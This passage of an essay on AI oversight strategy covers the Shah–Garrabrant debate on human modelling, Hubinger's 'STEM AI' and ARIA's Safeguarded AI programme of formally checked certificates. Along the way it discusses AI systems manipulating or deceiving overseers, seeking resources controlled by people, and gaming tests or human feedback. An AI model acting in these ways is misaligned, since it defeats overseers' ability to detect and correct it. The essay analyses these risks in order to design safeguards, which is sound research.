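Shah changed his mind about one part of this during the conversation. People who only mark a system's answers to physics problems reveal little about themselves, but they reveal much more if they also comment on its reasoning. Shah guessed that such comments might increase the information about people in a physics system tenfold but add only about 1 percent to a marketing system, though he said he had made up the figure of ten. He still thought the reasoning was worth overseeing, because a system trained only on results could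 reach them in ways that nobody understands or wants.

Garrabrant accepted that this was a real risk. His reason for avoiding human models had also changed since 2019 and now concerned what overseers can detect. He thought overseers might learn to tell whether a system was thinking about physics or about people. He was much more pessimistic about telling whether a system thinking about people was trying to help or manipulate them. A ban on all thinking about people would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation alone.

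Shah was more optimistic about oversight. He agreed that a physics system might be safer if it was only somewhat more capable than people, because it would have to understand people before it could deceive them. But he thought a far more capable system might seek resources, discover that people control those resources, and learn about people very quickly. He thought a plan based on human feedback was many orders of magnitude more likely to work. Garrabrant wasn't confident that either approach was safer, and wanted researchers to study both because their risks differ.

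The disagreement depends largely on whether overseers can recognise manipulation by reading a system's reasoning. If they can, Shah's approach keeps a valuable safeguard, but otherwise their comments may mainly teach the system what overseers like to read.

### A system that knows only science

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, described the purest form of Garrabrant's approach, "STEM AI", in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). The system would train only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would use tools to inspect its internal workings and make sure it wasn't modeling anything else. People would choose the problems and decide how to use the solutions.

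Hubinger thought STEM AI could still be hugely valuable, for example by helping to cure major diseases. But it might create another model that wasn't restricted to scientific and technical subjects. It also couldn't help to align other AI systems, since that work requires thinking about what people want. It could therefore speed up technology, including the development of more dangerous AI, without making that AI safer.

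Some narrow systems can do checkable work without modeling people. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and Go programs have reached superhuman strength by playing against themselves. But Shah expected general scientific reasoning to be much easier to learn from people than from scratch, and developers have taken that route. They train the leading general models on enormous amounts of human text, so even a model that is writing a formal proof has already learned a great deal about people.

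### A checker that nobody can flatter

An audit can also be independent when the system knows about people, as long as the checker doesn't depend on human approval. Knowing how to persuade people doesn't help a model when Lean's kernel checks its proof. Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), tries to extend this kind of checking from mathematics to software and physical systems.

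*Safeguarded AI*, by the programme's director, Ammann, describes an approach that uses a mathematical model of the system, a specification of acceptable behaviour, and a certificate, which is evidence that the system meets the specification. A specification might limit how much the system can raise the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. The AI finds the certificate, which is the hard part, and a small trusted program checks it.

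A Lyapunov function is a certificate of stability. Suppose a controller is meant to keep a power grid at 50 hertz, and let *d* be the grid's distance from that frequency. If the controller halves *d* every second, then the Lyapunov function *V* = *d*<sup>2</sup> falls to a quarter of its value every second. *V* is zero only at 50 hertz, so the grid must settle there. For a real grid, a suitable *V* may be very hard to find, but a proposed one can be much easier to check.

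The approach has some practical evidence behind it. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Proofs for large systems have taken too much work, and ARIA hopes AI will change that.

The programme has narrowed its applications since it began in 2024. It had planned to pay a team to develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs, but stopped the selection in late 2025. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that David Dalrymple, the programme's founder, had come to expect general models to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million into tools for checking the models' work. It also cancelled the next round of projects on physical systems. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight cybersecurity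 projects sharing £22 million. Ammann writes that international agreement on letting powerful AI act only through verified gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme is due to end in 2027.

ARIA uses systems that model people but places its trust in the checker. Dalrymple argues that a proof is much harder to game than a set of tests. As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on the specification and the assumptions behind it, and she wants tools that show reviewers edge cases and hidden assumptions. She also lists open challenges, including how the people affected should decide which risks are acceptable.

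Writing specifications takes knowledge of the people involved. One ARIA team interviewed more than 80 professionals for its work on pharmaceutical supply chains. AI could also help by asking people what they want and drafting the specification for them to approve. But the model writing the draft would have learned from human text, so if officials approved a persuasive but incomplete draft, they would have no independent audit of it.
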